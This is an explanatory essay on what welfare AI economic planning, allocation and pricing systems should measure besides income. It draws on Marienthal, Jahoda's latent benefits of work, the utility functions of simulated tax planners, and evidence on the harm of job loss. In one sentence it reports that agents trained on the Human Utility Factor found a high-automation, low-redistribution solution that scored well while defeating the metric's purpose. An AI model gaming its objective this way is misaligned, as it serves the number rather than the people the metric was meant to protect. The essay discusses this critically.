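# What welfare AI-driven economic systems should track beyond income

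## What employment provides besides pay, and what it means for a system to track welfare

In economics, welfare means how well people's lives go for them. Governments and firms seldom measure it directly. They mostly measure income and treat more of it as better, and they carry this habit into the software they now use for economic decisions. Policy-planning tools search, so far mostly in simulation, for the taxes and benefits that score best on some formula. Allocation tools help employment offices decide which jobseekers to help first. Recommendation and advice tools steer people towards particular vacancies or courses. Firms also decide how fast to replace staff with AI, sometimes using software forecasts. In every case, somebody has to specify what counts as people ending up better or worse off.

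Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company earns 3,000 euros a month. An AI system takes over her work, the company closes the post, and a public fund pays her 3,000 euros a month from then on. She has experienced displacement, which is the loss of a job, or of the chance to get one, because a machine or AI system now does the work. A system that records only income would show no change. Many labour-market models would count her as better off, since she has the same money and some forty more free hours a week. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) points out that such models assume that working time is less desirable than leisure and that pay has to make up for it. Whether she has lost anything depends on what her job gave her besides pay, which income data don't measure.

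### Marienthal

The best-known evidence on what employment provides besides pay comes from Marienthal, an Austrian settlement of about 1,500 people that had grown up around a single textile factory. The factory shut in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. By 1932, only about eighty residents had work, according to *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932).

A team of psychologists from Vienna spent about 120 working days in Marienthal in the winter and spring of 1931–32. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel explain in *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933, that nobody on the team was to just observe. The researchers handed out second-hand clothes, taught pattern design and ran a free medical clinic, and took notes as they worked. They opened a file on each of the 478 families and asked eighty people to record how they had spent a day, hour by hour.

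The time sheets were hard to use because men would assign a whole hour to waking the children or to walking 300 yards home from the park. One man's entry for the time before lunch was "In the meantime midday comes around." Eighty-eight of a hundred men wore no watch. The researchers gave up on hourly totals and classified half-days instead. Sitting at home, strolling or standing about in the street took up 35 per cent of the men's mornings and 41 per cent of their afternoons.

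Late in the fieldwork, somebody noticed that the men crossed the main street more slowly than the women, so the team watched from a window, timing the walkers and counting their stops. Thirty-nine of 68 men stopped at least three times, compared with three of 32 women. Among people who walked a fair distance without stopping, ten of 17 women kept up three miles an hour, compared with seven of 33 men.

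The workers' library records showed the same pattern. Loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for loans and had expanded its collection shortly before the factory closed. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930, despite a special price for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics, which cost more than twice that price, fell by 27 per cent. People had far more time but did less with it, and the price of books or newspapers does not explain why.

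Poverty in general might explain why people stopped reading, since hungry and worried people may well do so however their days are organised. Household incomes had dropped to about a quarter of normal wages, and Jahoda and colleagues found that a family's state of mind followed its budget closely. Families they classed as "unbroken" had on average 34 schillings a month per consumer unit (a head count adjusted for household make-up), the "resigned" had 30, those "in despair" 25 and the "apathetic" 19. The classification also depended on judgement. The book estimates that 7 per cent of all families were broken, while Lazarsfeld had earlier put the share of the population at 39 per cent. And the study had no comparison town where people had lost their work but kept their money, as the claims handler has.

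The study did allow a comparison with women, though, who lived on the same shrunken budgets as the men. Many of them had also lost factory jobs, but they still had households to run, and the researchers found no sign that their sense of time had broken down. This comparison is the closest the study comes to separating the effects of having little money from those of having nothing that has to be done. It is weak evidence, because men and women in 1930s Austria differed in many other ways. Housework still gave the women things they had to do, as a job would, but nearly all of them wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night. "It's not only for the money," said one, aged twenty-nine, and several gave reasons such as company and a change of scene.

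### Pay and the five latent benefits

Marie Jahoda turned such observations into a theory in the early 1980s. She borrowed from sociology the distinction between an institution's manifest functions, which people intend, and its latent functions, which nobody intends. A job's manifest benefit is pay, and its latent benefits are time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and shared purpose. Jahoda held that each latent benefit meets a lasting psychological need. She argued that people need time structure because school and then work impose a timetable on them from early childhood, so most never learn to make their own. She also argued that they need regular activity because they tend towards idleness unless something outside them sets a goal.

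Paul and colleagues tested the theory by pooling 106 studies published between 1980 and 2019. The table shows their results alongside what each benefit might have been in the claims handler's working week. The "gap" is the difference between the average scores of employed and unemployed people, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The "weight" is the difference in mental health, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that benefit but have the same scores on the other five.

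| Benefit | In the claims handler's job | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (manifest) | 3,000 euros a month | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | Friday evening feels different from Tuesday | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Social contact | Lunch with people who are not family | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Status and identity | An answer to "what do you do?" | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Regular activity | Files that need an answer by noon | 0.51 | 0.03 |
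| Shared purpose | Families get their roofs repaired | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Unemployed people reported less of everything on the list, and all six benefits together accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in mental health. These are correlations from surveys taken at one point in time. Depression may lead someone to lose a job and to describe any day as empty, so the weights don't show how much better someone would feel if a programme restored their time structure. Pay has the largest weight in the table, which is evidence against Jahoda's belief that the modern welfare state had made the financial side of unemployment a minor matter. It fits the rival theory of the psychologist David Fryer, who traced most of the harm to lost income. Social contact has little weight. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, cites European surveys in which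 unemployed people did not necessarily see less of friends and family.

Jahoda also made the stronger claim that employment is the only institution that supplies enough of the latent benefits regularly enough, so hobbies and volunteering can supplement a job but not replace it. She was ready to act on a similar view early on. Christian Fleck, introducing the English edition of the book by Jahoda and colleagues, recounts that she returned to Marienthal in late 1933 and argued for the new authoritarian regime's compulsory labour scheme. He writes that she opposed the regime but thought only work of some kind could counter the resignation.

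One can accept the list without the stronger claim. Jobs happen to provide these five benefits, but someone who loses a job may keep any benefit they also get from singing in a choir, caring for a sick parent or taking a course. The five benefits are more useful to a system designer than employment status because researchers can survey people with and without jobs about each one. Kasy and Lehner (2023) did so in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, when the same town piloted a job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one.

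### Three kinds of subjective wellbeing

The latent benefits are possible causes of a good life. To find out whether someone's life has become worse, researchers usually ask the person, and the answer depends on what the question is about. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for official surveys, divides subjective wellbeing into three components.

Life satisfaction, which psychologists also call evaluative wellbeing, is a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Affective wellbeing is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment, and questions about it are most accurate when they cover a short period, such as the previous day. Eudaimonic wellbeing is a person's sense of meaning, purpose, growth and autonomy. A typical question, from the Gallup World Poll, is "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

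The three can diverge because they depend on different things. To rate their life satisfaction, people compare their circumstances with a standard, such as what they expected to be doing at forty-five. Mood depends heavily on what they are doing at the time. Chan and colleagues report research in which employed and unemployed people had much the same average mood over the day, but the unemployed were considerably less satisfied with their lives. The proposed explanation is that many people do not enjoy working, and the unemployed spend those hours on something more pleasant. Suppose an employed person rates eight hours of work at 4 and eight hours of free time at 6, for an average of 5. An unemployed person who rates all sixteen waking hours at 5 has the same average, even though each free hour feels worse than the employed person's.

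The measures also differ in how they relate to income. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, shows that average life satisfaction across countries rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of income per head, with a correlation of about 0.8. Meaning doesn't follow this pattern. In a comparison of 132 countries that Stevenson draws on, people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for religiosity. In Japanese surveys, richer people do report more *ikigai*, roughly a reason for living, but the link is much weaker than for life satisfaction, and volunteering and community life matter more. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of what happens to one person whose income changes, but they are enough to rule out the assumption that a rise in income brings all three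 kinds of wellbeing with it.

So the claims handler could accurately report pleasant days, a lower opinion of her life and no change in her sense of purpose.

### From one person to a population

A planner who has to choose between policies needs to compare whole populations. A social welfare function is a formula that turns how each person fares into one score for everybody. If $u_1$ stands for how well the first person is doing, $u_2$ for the second and so on, the function is

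$$W = F(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n).$$

The choice of $F$ determines how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Suppose policy A leaves two people with incomes of 10,000 and 90,000, and policy B leaves each with 40,000. Adding up the incomes favours A, by 100,000 to 80,000. Adding up their logarithms favours B, and so does a rule that counts only the worse-off person's income. Some evidence supports using the logarithm. If life satisfaction rises with log income, as Stevenson finds, an extra 1,000 raises it about five times as much for someone with an income of 20,000 as for someone with 100,000, which is the utilitarian argument for redistribution.

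No choice of $F$ can account for something the $u$'s omit. If each $u$ depends only on income, two situations with identical incomes get the same score, however much weight the formula gives to equality or to the poor. The claims handler's situations before and after displacement are an example.

Economists still have reasons to use income. Payroll and tax records already contain it. Incomes can be compared between people, at least after adjusting for prices, whereas one person's self-rating of 7 out of 10 may be another's 8. The most important reason is that people can use money for ends they choose themselves. The claims handler may want quiet mornings, or travel, or to support a brother, and no official or software has to rank these to measure her income. A system that scored her on time structure would build in a view about how she ought to live.

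That last argument is strongest where money can replace what a person has lost. The claims handler can pay for an evening class and get some routine and company. It is less clear what she could buy that would make other people depend on her work.

### Three senses of "track"

An instruction for a system to track life satisfaction as well as income is ambiguous. Life satisfaction could be part of the objective, the quantity the system is built to maximise. It could have a floor, a minimum level that the system may not trade away for any gain in the objective. Or it could be a monitored indicator, which people use to judge the system but which the system does not maximise.

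Whether a system includes welfare in its objective, sets a floor for it or only monitors it can change the decision. A planner might compare two speeds of automation for a region. The fast plan raises average income by 4 per cent and the slow one by 3 per cent. Forecasts put 30 per cent of displaced workers below 5 on the life-satisfaction scale under the fast plan and 12 per cent under the slow one. If life satisfaction is in the objective, the choice depends on how many points of satisfaction the designer has decided a percentage point of income is worth. A floor that allows no more than 15 per cent of displaced workers below 5 rules out the fast plan, even if it would raise income by 10 per cent. With monitoring alone, the fast plan goes ahead, the 30 per cent appear in next year's survey, and what happens next depends on whether anyone has the authority to slow the automation.

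The requirements for the measure also differ by role. An objective needs weights that set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, and it rewards anything that raises the recorded number, even if people's lives stay the same. A floor needs only a threshold, but it gives no credit for improvements above it. An indicator can be less precise than an objective or a floor.

Governments use life satisfaction mainly as an indicator. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries collected it in nationally representative household surveys to follow trends and get early warning of problems in health or employment. Some also use it in cost-benefit analysis of particular policies, which is closer to treating it as an objective. Neither use changes the software at an employment office, which can still rank jobseekers by their chance of finding paid work.

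## What AI planning systems maximise today

AI systems that plan for a whole economy still work only in simulation, but they are worth studying because their designers had to write a formula for how well people are doing. Anyone can check such a formula for omissions by changing one thing about a simulated person's life, holding everything else fixed, and working out whether the score changes. If the score stays the same, that thing has no influence on the system's choices. If it moves the wrong way, the system will work against what its designer may have wanted.

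Most of these systems contain two formulas. One gives each simulated worker's utility, the economist's term for how well off someone is. The planner maximises the other, the social welfare function, which may or may not use the workers' utilities.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) introduced a design that several later planners build on. It works on two levels, both trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. On the lower level, four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Their skills differ, so one may earn 10 coins for a house and another 30. On the upper level, a planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each simulated year and returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. The workers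 learn which actions bring the most reward under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes bring it the most reward once the workers have adapted.

A worker's utility is the value of its coins minus its accumulated labour. Every action, such as moving or building, adds to the labour total and raises utility only through the coins it brings in. During training, workers who faced the full labour penalty before they knew how to earn were liable to stop working, so Zheng and colleagues phased the penalty in.

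The planner had one of two objectives, depending on the run. The first was

$$W = \text{equality} \times \text{productivity}.$$

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins have an equality of 0.67, so the planner's score is 100 × 0.67 = 67. If higher taxes discouraged some building but left each worker with 22 coins, the total would fall to 88 and the score would rise to 88. The formula leaves out labour, so the score would still be 88 if the four worked twice as long for the same coins.

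The second objective was a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, with more weight on lower-income workers. Labour reduces utility, so this objective does count work, as a cost.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with no taxes, with a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the AI planner set nearly the same taxes, which is a good sign that the method works. In the grid world with four workers, it beat the Saez taxes by about 12 per cent on equality times productivity and 8 per cent on weighted utility. With ten workers the margins were 8.6 and 2 per cent. The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect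 anyone else's income. In the simulation, when the tax on the best builder rose, it bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less.

These percentages measure improvement on a score the designers chose, and a different score can reverse a ranking. The Saez taxes always beat the US schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same caveat about the AI planner's results, and adds that the results depend on the assumption that people respond to tax only through the actions the simulation offers. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their conclusions were not meant for use in the real world.

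### Language models as workers and planner

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the two levels but used language models for both the workers and the planner. Their main experiments had 100 workers, each with a written persona, such as a 45-year-old teacher who values social safety nets, and an earning power drawn from US census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. The planner read a record of earlier tax schedules and their scores, then proposed changing each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points.

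In the basic version, a worker's utility is

$$u = \frac{z^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, l^{\delta}.$$

Here $z$ is income after tax, including the worker's equal share of the revenue, and $l$ is hours worked. The first term is the value of money, and $\eta$ sets how fast an extra euro loses value as a person gets richer. At $\eta = 0$ every euro counts the same, and as $\eta$ approaches 1 the term becomes the logarithm of income, the shape that life-satisfaction data support. The second term is the burden of work, where $\psi$ sets its size and $\delta$ sets how steeply it rises with hours. When $\delta$ is above 1, the fortieth hour adds more to the burden than the first.

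The planner maximises

$$W = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is worker $i$'s income before tax, which equals skill times hours. A worker who earns 20,000 therefore counts five times as much as one who earns 100,000.

In a test with the seven US tax brackets, the language-model planner scored 93 per cent higher than the actual US rates. A benchmark that the researchers label Saez, which they found by searching for better rates around the planner's own solution, scored 114 per cent higher than the US rates. The benchmark also scored higher than the planner in a simpler test with three brackets. The paper's abstract refers to improving on Saez solutions, but the planner scored somewhat lower in these results.

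The seven-bracket test used a variant of the utility function with a "satisfaction" flag. The language model that plays a worker judges whether that worker is satisfied, and a "no" subtracts a fixed penalty, large enough that a tax rate one bracket out of line halves the worker's utility. The flag measures satisfaction with taxes rather than with life. In the published example, an entrepreneur who earns about 180,000 dollars works out that he keeps 68 cents of his next dollar and pays 22 per cent overall, finds both figures within his limits, and declares himself satisfied. Simulated entrepreneurs become dissatisfied when they work more than 50 hours a week, but only because the extra income attracts a higher rate. The flag does not cover whether a worker has company, a routine or a purpose. Some of the 93 per cent gain may come from flags that changed from "no" to "yes", since the new taxes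 removed nearly all of the penalty for the worker whose history the paper plots.

### Setting the hours to zero

We can now apply the formula to the claims handler from the previous section. She has 3,000 euros a month after tax and works 40 hours a week. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5, $\psi$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 2, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Money term | Cost of work | Utility |
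|---|---|---|---|
| In her job, 40 hours | 107.5 | 16 | 91.5 |
| Displaced, 0 hours, same income | 107.5 | 0 | 107.5 |

Her utility rises by 16, which is exactly the cost-of-work term. Other values would change the size of the gain but not its direction, because the money terms cancel:

$$u(z, 0) - u(z, l) = \psi\, l^{\delta}.$$

The right-hand side is positive for anyone who worked, so a displaced worker with full compensation always counts as better off, whatever the job was like or she says about losing it. The formula also implies that full compensation is wasteful. With no hours to work, she reaches her old utility of 91.5 on about 2,190 euros, so a planner could cut her income by 27 per cent and record no loss.

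The planner weights each worker's utility by one divided by her pre-tax income, which is skill times hours. A fully displaced worker has no hours, so her pre-tax income is zero, her weight is undefined, and the formula as printed can't score her. It can score a worker who is half displaced. If the claims handler drops to 20 hours and a transfer tops up her income, her utility rises from 91.5 to 103.5, and her weight doubles because her earnings halve. Her contribution to the total more than doubles, mostly because of the weight.

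Workers in the simulations earn by working, so a planner that induced everyone to stop would have no output to redistribute. Displacement by AI breaks this link between work and output, since machines keep producing after people stop working. Some simulated governments can already pay people without requiring work. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income to TaxAI, another economic simulator, and a learned policy chooses what fraction of GDP to distribute. If the utility function assumed that work itself only lowers utility, such a tool would treat mass displacement as a gain once the transfers were large enough.

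### Why the formula treats work as a cost

Karten and colleagues state that their framework does not rely on any particular utility function, and Zheng and colleagues say that a designer can choose any policy objective. Both chose the textbook form, which goes back to the theory of income tax that James Mirrlees published in 1971 and allows comparison with known solutions such as the Saez formula.

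The assumption is also sensible for Mirrlees's question of how far a government can tax people before they work less. The answer depends on the last hour of the week. Few people would work a forty-first hour for nothing, so treating that hour as a burden fits how they behave. But displacement takes away all forty hours. Someone might gain a good deal from the first twenty, feel indifferent about the next ten and resent the last ten. For that person, the working week as a whole is a benefit even though the marginal hour is a burden. Data on how people adjust their hours when taxes change can show that the marginal hour is a burden, but they reveal little about whether the whole week is a benefit.

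The textbook form assumes that every hour of work lowers welfare, as the last hour does. That may be right for some jobs, and a person who leaves dangerous or degrading work on full pay probably is better off. But the formula fixes the sign of work's effect on welfare in advance, for every job and every worker, so no survey result could change it. Adding a term for the latent benefits of work would let the sign vary, but that term would have to be estimated.

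### Later planners

A planner's real objective is harder to identify when the planner is a language model rather than a trained network. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, with language models as both households and government. The researchers scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity, measuring both from household wealth. From about the fortieth month, the TaxAgent planner scored higher than the US tax schedule, the Saez formula and no taxes.

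The planner's instructions differed from the score, however. The prompt showed it past figures for equality and productivity and told it to "build a society that you consider best for society". There is no formula to inspect, so we cannot know how the model interpreted this, or whether it gave any weight to work or purpose. It also had little information. The sample prompt lists last month's incomes, seven of which are zero, without indicating whether those households had retired, taken a break or lost a job. Wang and colleagues did report unemployment, which settled between 2 and 5 per cent under TaxAgent, but as a side effect, or in the previous section's terms, a monitored indicator.

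Most of the successors keep the older scores. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) returns to the AI Economist's grid world with a better planner and still uses equality times productivity as its indicator of social welfare. In *Economic World Model* (2026), Mi, Ming and colleagues trained simulated households on survey data and tuned the economy to match national statistics. Their forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 per cent of actual output and consumption. Under a simulated epidemic, a language model that tried out tax policies in this simulation before choosing one reached a GDP 10.29 per cent higher than a language model that chose directly. The simulation is much closer to real data than in 2022, but the paper's headline measure of success is GDP, and its utility function for households is still the value of consumption minus a penalty for hours worked.

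*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes a score that multiplies together agency, wellbeing and economic stability. The share of the workforce in employment counts towards both agency and stability. With the paper's standard settings, a fall in that share from 95 to 85 per cent cuts the overall score by about 20 per cent.

Wellbeing, though, depends only on time with family and time to rest. The model starts from a week with 40 hours of work, 7 of family time and 8 of rest, and sets wellbeing at 1. If automation removes all 40 working hours and the person splits them evenly between family and rest, wellbeing becomes

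$$\sqrt{\tfrac{27}{7}} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{28}{8}} \approx 3.7.$$

Losing all one's work is unlikely to nearly quadruple wellbeing, and surveys of unemployed people suggest that wellbeing falls. The employment share partly offsets this, but it only counts how many people have jobs. A job that its holder finds pointless therefore adds as much as the claims handler's, and someone who has replaced every latent benefit of work through a choir and a course still counts as a loss. Kandasamy also trained learning agents to maximise the score, and they found a solution with high automation and little redistribution, which scored well but defeated the metric's purpose.

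The table shows how each score does on the claims handler's test, in which she loses her job but keeps her income, and a machine produces what she used to.

| Score | How work enters | Effect of her displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: equality times productivity | Not at all | None |
| Zheng and colleagues: weighted utility | As a cost | Rises |
| Karten and colleagues: weighted utility | As a cost | Her utility rises, but her weight is undefined |
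| Wang and colleagues: equality times productivity | Not at all | None |
| Mi and colleagues: simulated GDP | Only through output | None |
| Kandasamy: Human Utility Factor | As a head count, and as time lost to family and rest | Rises with her free time, falls with the employment share |

### How a socially minded AI company would set its prices

Governments influence how fast displacement happens, and a company that sells AI can also slow it by charging more. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out what a company should charge if it cares about society as well as profit, as several leading AI companies say they do. Lehr works at the International Monetary Fund. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

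In their model, one company controls an AI that can do the work of some occupation. Its objective adds up three things: profit, the welfare of households, and a penalty for every household whose wages fall below their earlier level. The penalty is proportional, so a loss of 10,000 dollars weighs more for a cashier than for an economist. The best price $P$ then satisfies

$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{1 - \mu + D + S}{\varepsilon}.$$

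$MC$ is the cost of supplying one more unit of AI work, and $\varepsilon$ measures how sharply demand falls when the price rises. $\mu$ is the weight on household welfare, $D$ is concern about who gains and loses, and $S$ is the wage penalty. For a company that maximises only profit, $\mu$, $D$ and $S$ are zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 3, it charges 50 per cent above cost. If $\mu$ is 0.5 while $D$ and $S$ stay at zero, the markup is 20 per cent, because cheaper AI benefits everyone who buys what it helps to make. The wage penalty raises the price again, which slows adoption and gives workers time to move.

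Lehr and Restrepo calculated prices for 525 US occupations, assuming an AI that does the work at half the cost of a person. At launch, a company that balances all the concerns would add 33 per cent to the cost of AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 per cent for AI that replaces highly paid ones. A company that wants only profit would add about 32 per cent for both. As workers move to other jobs, at an assumed 4 per cent a year, the balanced company's markup settles at 20 per cent for all occupations. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the most useful thing a powerful AI company can do is keep its prices low, except perhaps in the first years.

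Household welfare here means consumption. Unlike the tax planners, the model subtracts nothing for hours worked, so work is neither good nor bad in itself. Nobody becomes unemployed either. When AI competes with people who have a given skill, their wages fall and they gradually switch to another skill. In the model, displacement can therefore harm people only through their wages. Lehr and Restrepo mention status once, as one possible reason for a company to penalise wage losses, alongside fairness and avoiding public discontent. One could raise the penalty to stand in for other losses, but it would still depend on how much pay a person had lost.

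In an extension of the model, the government taxes and redistributes income, and the penalty applies to income after tax. Under full redistribution, a household's income no longer depends on its wages, so $D$ and $S$ both drop to zero. This removes even the part of the penalty that status was supposed to justify, although a transfer does not obviously restore status. If the claims handler lived under such a system, the company would have no reason to slow down on her account, and it would price the AI that replaces her as if nobody had done the work before.

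## Estimating the harm of job loss that lost income does not explain

A designer could correct the formulas in the previous section by adding one term for whatever a job gives people besides pay. Estimating the size of that term requires data on people who have lost jobs, and those data are hard to interpret for two reasons. Job loss usually cuts income too, so the unemployed may be unhappy because they are short of money. Unhappy or ill people also lose jobs more often, so some of the unemployed would have been unhappy anyway.

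Suppose Anna rates her life at 8 whether or not she has a job, Bernd rates his at 5 whether or not he has one, and Bernd is out of work more often. A survey on a single day would tend to find employed people happier, although losing a job changes nothing for either of them. A panel survey, which returns to the same people year after year, avoids this mistake by comparing Bernd with Bernd. Economists usually write the comparison as

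$$S_{it} = a_i + \beta \ln y_{it} - \gamma U_{it} + e_{it}.$$

$S_{it}$ is person $i$'s life satisfaction in year $t$, $y_{it}$ is income, and $U_{it}$ is 1 if the person is unemployed and 0 otherwise. $a_i$ is the person's usual level of satisfaction, 8 for Anna and 5 for Bernd. It doesn't change from year to year, so it drops out when researchers compare two years of one person's life. $\beta$ is how much satisfaction rises with income, and $e_{it}$ is everything else that varies. $\gamma$ is the harm of being unemployed at a given income, the term the planners lack.

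Panel data can still give a wrong estimate. If Bernd loses his job because he fell ill, the equation counts the harm from his illness as harm from the job loss. Researchers therefore also study plant closures, in which everyone loses their job regardless of health.

### Panel studies

*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998), the classic panel study, uses 20,944 yearly interviews with West German men aged 20 to 64 from 1984 to 1989. In the first year, employed men rated their lives at 7.6 on average and unemployed men at 5.6. Ratings fell by 1.19 points among men who went from a job to unemployment between two interviews, and rose by 1.12 among men who went the other way. They hardly changed among men who kept their jobs or stayed unemployed.

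Little of the two-point gap existed before the job loss. In 1984, employed men who would be unemployed at a later interview rated their lives about a third of a point below the average employed man. Unhappy men quitting their jobs does not seem to explain the gap either, because ratings fell by 1.40 points among men whose job ended through bankruptcy, rationalisation or trouble with a supervisor, and by 0.89 among those who left voluntarily.

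Winkelmann and Winkelmann held constant each household's total income after taxes and benefits. They sorted the ratings into two groups, 8 or higher and 7 or lower, because their chosen statistical method works only with two outcomes. If a man has a 50 per cent chance of rating his life at 8 or higher, their main estimate is that unemployment cuts that chance to about 28 per cent, even if his household's income stays the same. Doubling that income would raise his chance from 50 to only 52 per cent.

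These large effects come from men in one country. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find smaller ones. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples from 29 longitudinal studies in rich countries. Unemployed people scored 0.25 standard deviations lower than employed people on life satisfaction and 0.22 lower on mental health. Only four of the studies reported how much wellbeing changed when people became unemployed. In those, life satisfaction fell by 0.28 standard deviations, about half the drop in the German panel.

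In the older meta-analyses that Gedikli and colleagues review, the estimated harm depends heavily on study design. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, who covered research from 1963 to 2004, found a gap in mental health of 0.54 standard deviations between employed and unemployed people. When they looked only at people moving into unemployment, the change was 0.19. Selection probably accounts for part of the difference, since people in poor mental health are more likely to lose a job and may take longer to find another. Gedikli and colleagues found that unemployment lowers later wellbeing and that low wellbeing raises the chance of later unemployment. But the 0.54 figure also includes many people who had been unemployed for years, while the 0.19 figure covers people only a few months into unemployment.

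So 0.2 is a cautious estimate of the harm that job loss causes to mental health, and 0.5 is almost certainly too high. Neither isolates the part of the harm that lost income does not explain.

### Plant closures

Deaths are a useful outcome because they don't depend on how anyone uses a rating scale. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, followed 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. All had worked full-time in the private sector, with little or no unemployment in the preceding years. The comparison group was 629,902 records of similar men at plants that were neither closing nor shrinking.

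Closing plants tend to be smaller and younger than others, so their workers differ somewhat from the average. Browning and Heinesen therefore estimated each man's probability $p$ of working at a plant about to close, given his age, pay, family, medical history and other characteristics. They then gave each man in the comparison group a weight of $p/(1-p)$. A man with a probability of 20 per cent got a weight of 0.25, and one with 5 per cent got about 0.05. After weighting, the two groups were nearly identical on every characteristic they checked, including earlier hospital stays.

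In the year of the closure, 120 of the displaced men died, compared with about 65 expected at the comparison group's death rate. Deaths from circulatory disease more than doubled. Suicides rose about fourfold, but the exact multiple is uncertain because there were so few cases (15 among the displaced men). Cancer deaths did not clearly change, which supports the method, because losing a job is unlikely to cause a fatal cancer within months.

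Chan and colleagues cite the published version of the study, in which mortality was 79 per cent higher in the year of displacement and 11 per cent higher twenty years later. The figures in the 2011 working paper are 84 and 10 per cent, and its tables show that the 10 per cent covers all deaths over the twenty years. In years 16 to 20 alone, the yearly death rate was about 7 per cent higher. The cumulative risk of death after twenty years was 11.7 per cent for displaced men and 10.6 per cent for the comparison group. An employer's closure therefore did more than bring forward deaths that were about to happen, since that alone would have left the displaced group with fewer deaths later on.

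Studies elsewhere agree that men's mortality rises in the first years after displacement, but not on whether the increase lasts. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvanian pay records to death records. It found that death rates for men with long service were 50 to 100 per cent higher in the year after displacement and still 10 to 15 per cent higher two decades later. If the increase never faded, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) covered every Swedish workplace closure in 1987 and 1988. It found that men's mortality was 44 per cent higher over the first four years, but found no effect after that.

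Studies of factory closures control for selection much better than for lost income. A man whose factory shuts loses his wages, colleagues and routine on the same day, and the mortality figures combine the effects of all three. Sullivan and von Wachter link the extra deaths closely to the men's lost earnings. These studies provide strong evidence that losing a job can kill, but little evidence about whether it would have killed a man who kept his pay.

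*The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) combines evidence from closures with panel data. The researchers interviewed German jobseekers every month, starting while all of them still had jobs they were at high risk of losing, and compared those who became unemployed with those who did not. Among people affected by mass layoffs or closures, life satisfaction fell between their last month of work and their first month of unemployment. Among people who had registered as jobseekers for other reasons, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Even the larger fall probably understates the harm, because everyone in the study knew their job was in danger. Lawes and colleagues cite yearly panels in which life satisfaction starts to decline years before a job ends.

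### Adaptation and scars

After many changes in circumstances, people's reported wellbeing drifts back towards its earlier level, a process psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Unemployed people's life satisfaction shows little sign of this. Lawes and colleagues found no adaptation in the first months of unemployment. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found that men's satisfaction did not depend on how long they had been out of work, and Gedikli and colleagues found larger harm in longer spells.

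Whether people recover once they have another job is more disputed. Some research suggests that unemployment causes scarring, meaning that wellbeing stays below its old level after re-employment. Chan and colleagues describe two recent studies with conflicting results. Tamkinat Rauf (2021) used updated methods on US data and found evidence against scarring. Andreas Eberl, Matthias Collischon and Tobias Wolbring (2023) applied the same methods to a long-running German panel and found that wellbeing was still lower at least five years after people returned to work.

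Since the methods were the same, differences between the countries may explain the results, but a scar is also hard to measure in any country. A woman might rate her life at 7.5 three years before losing her job, at 7 in her last year there, when rumours of layoffs have started, at 6 while unemployed, and at 7 in her next job. She has recovered completely if the baseline is her last year in the old job, but she has a scar of half a point if the baseline is two years earlier. If the new job is worse paid or less secure, that half-point may reflect the lower pay or security rather than lasting damage from unemployment.

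The averages that Winkelmann and Winkelmann published allow a rough check for lasting harm from past unemployment. Men who were employed in 1984 but unemployed at a later interview rated their lives 0.35 points below the average employed man in 1984. Men who were employed in 1989 but had been unemployed at an earlier interview rated theirs 0.32 points below the 1989 average. These gaps show no sign of lasting harm, although the group's membership changed over the years and the margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest effect.

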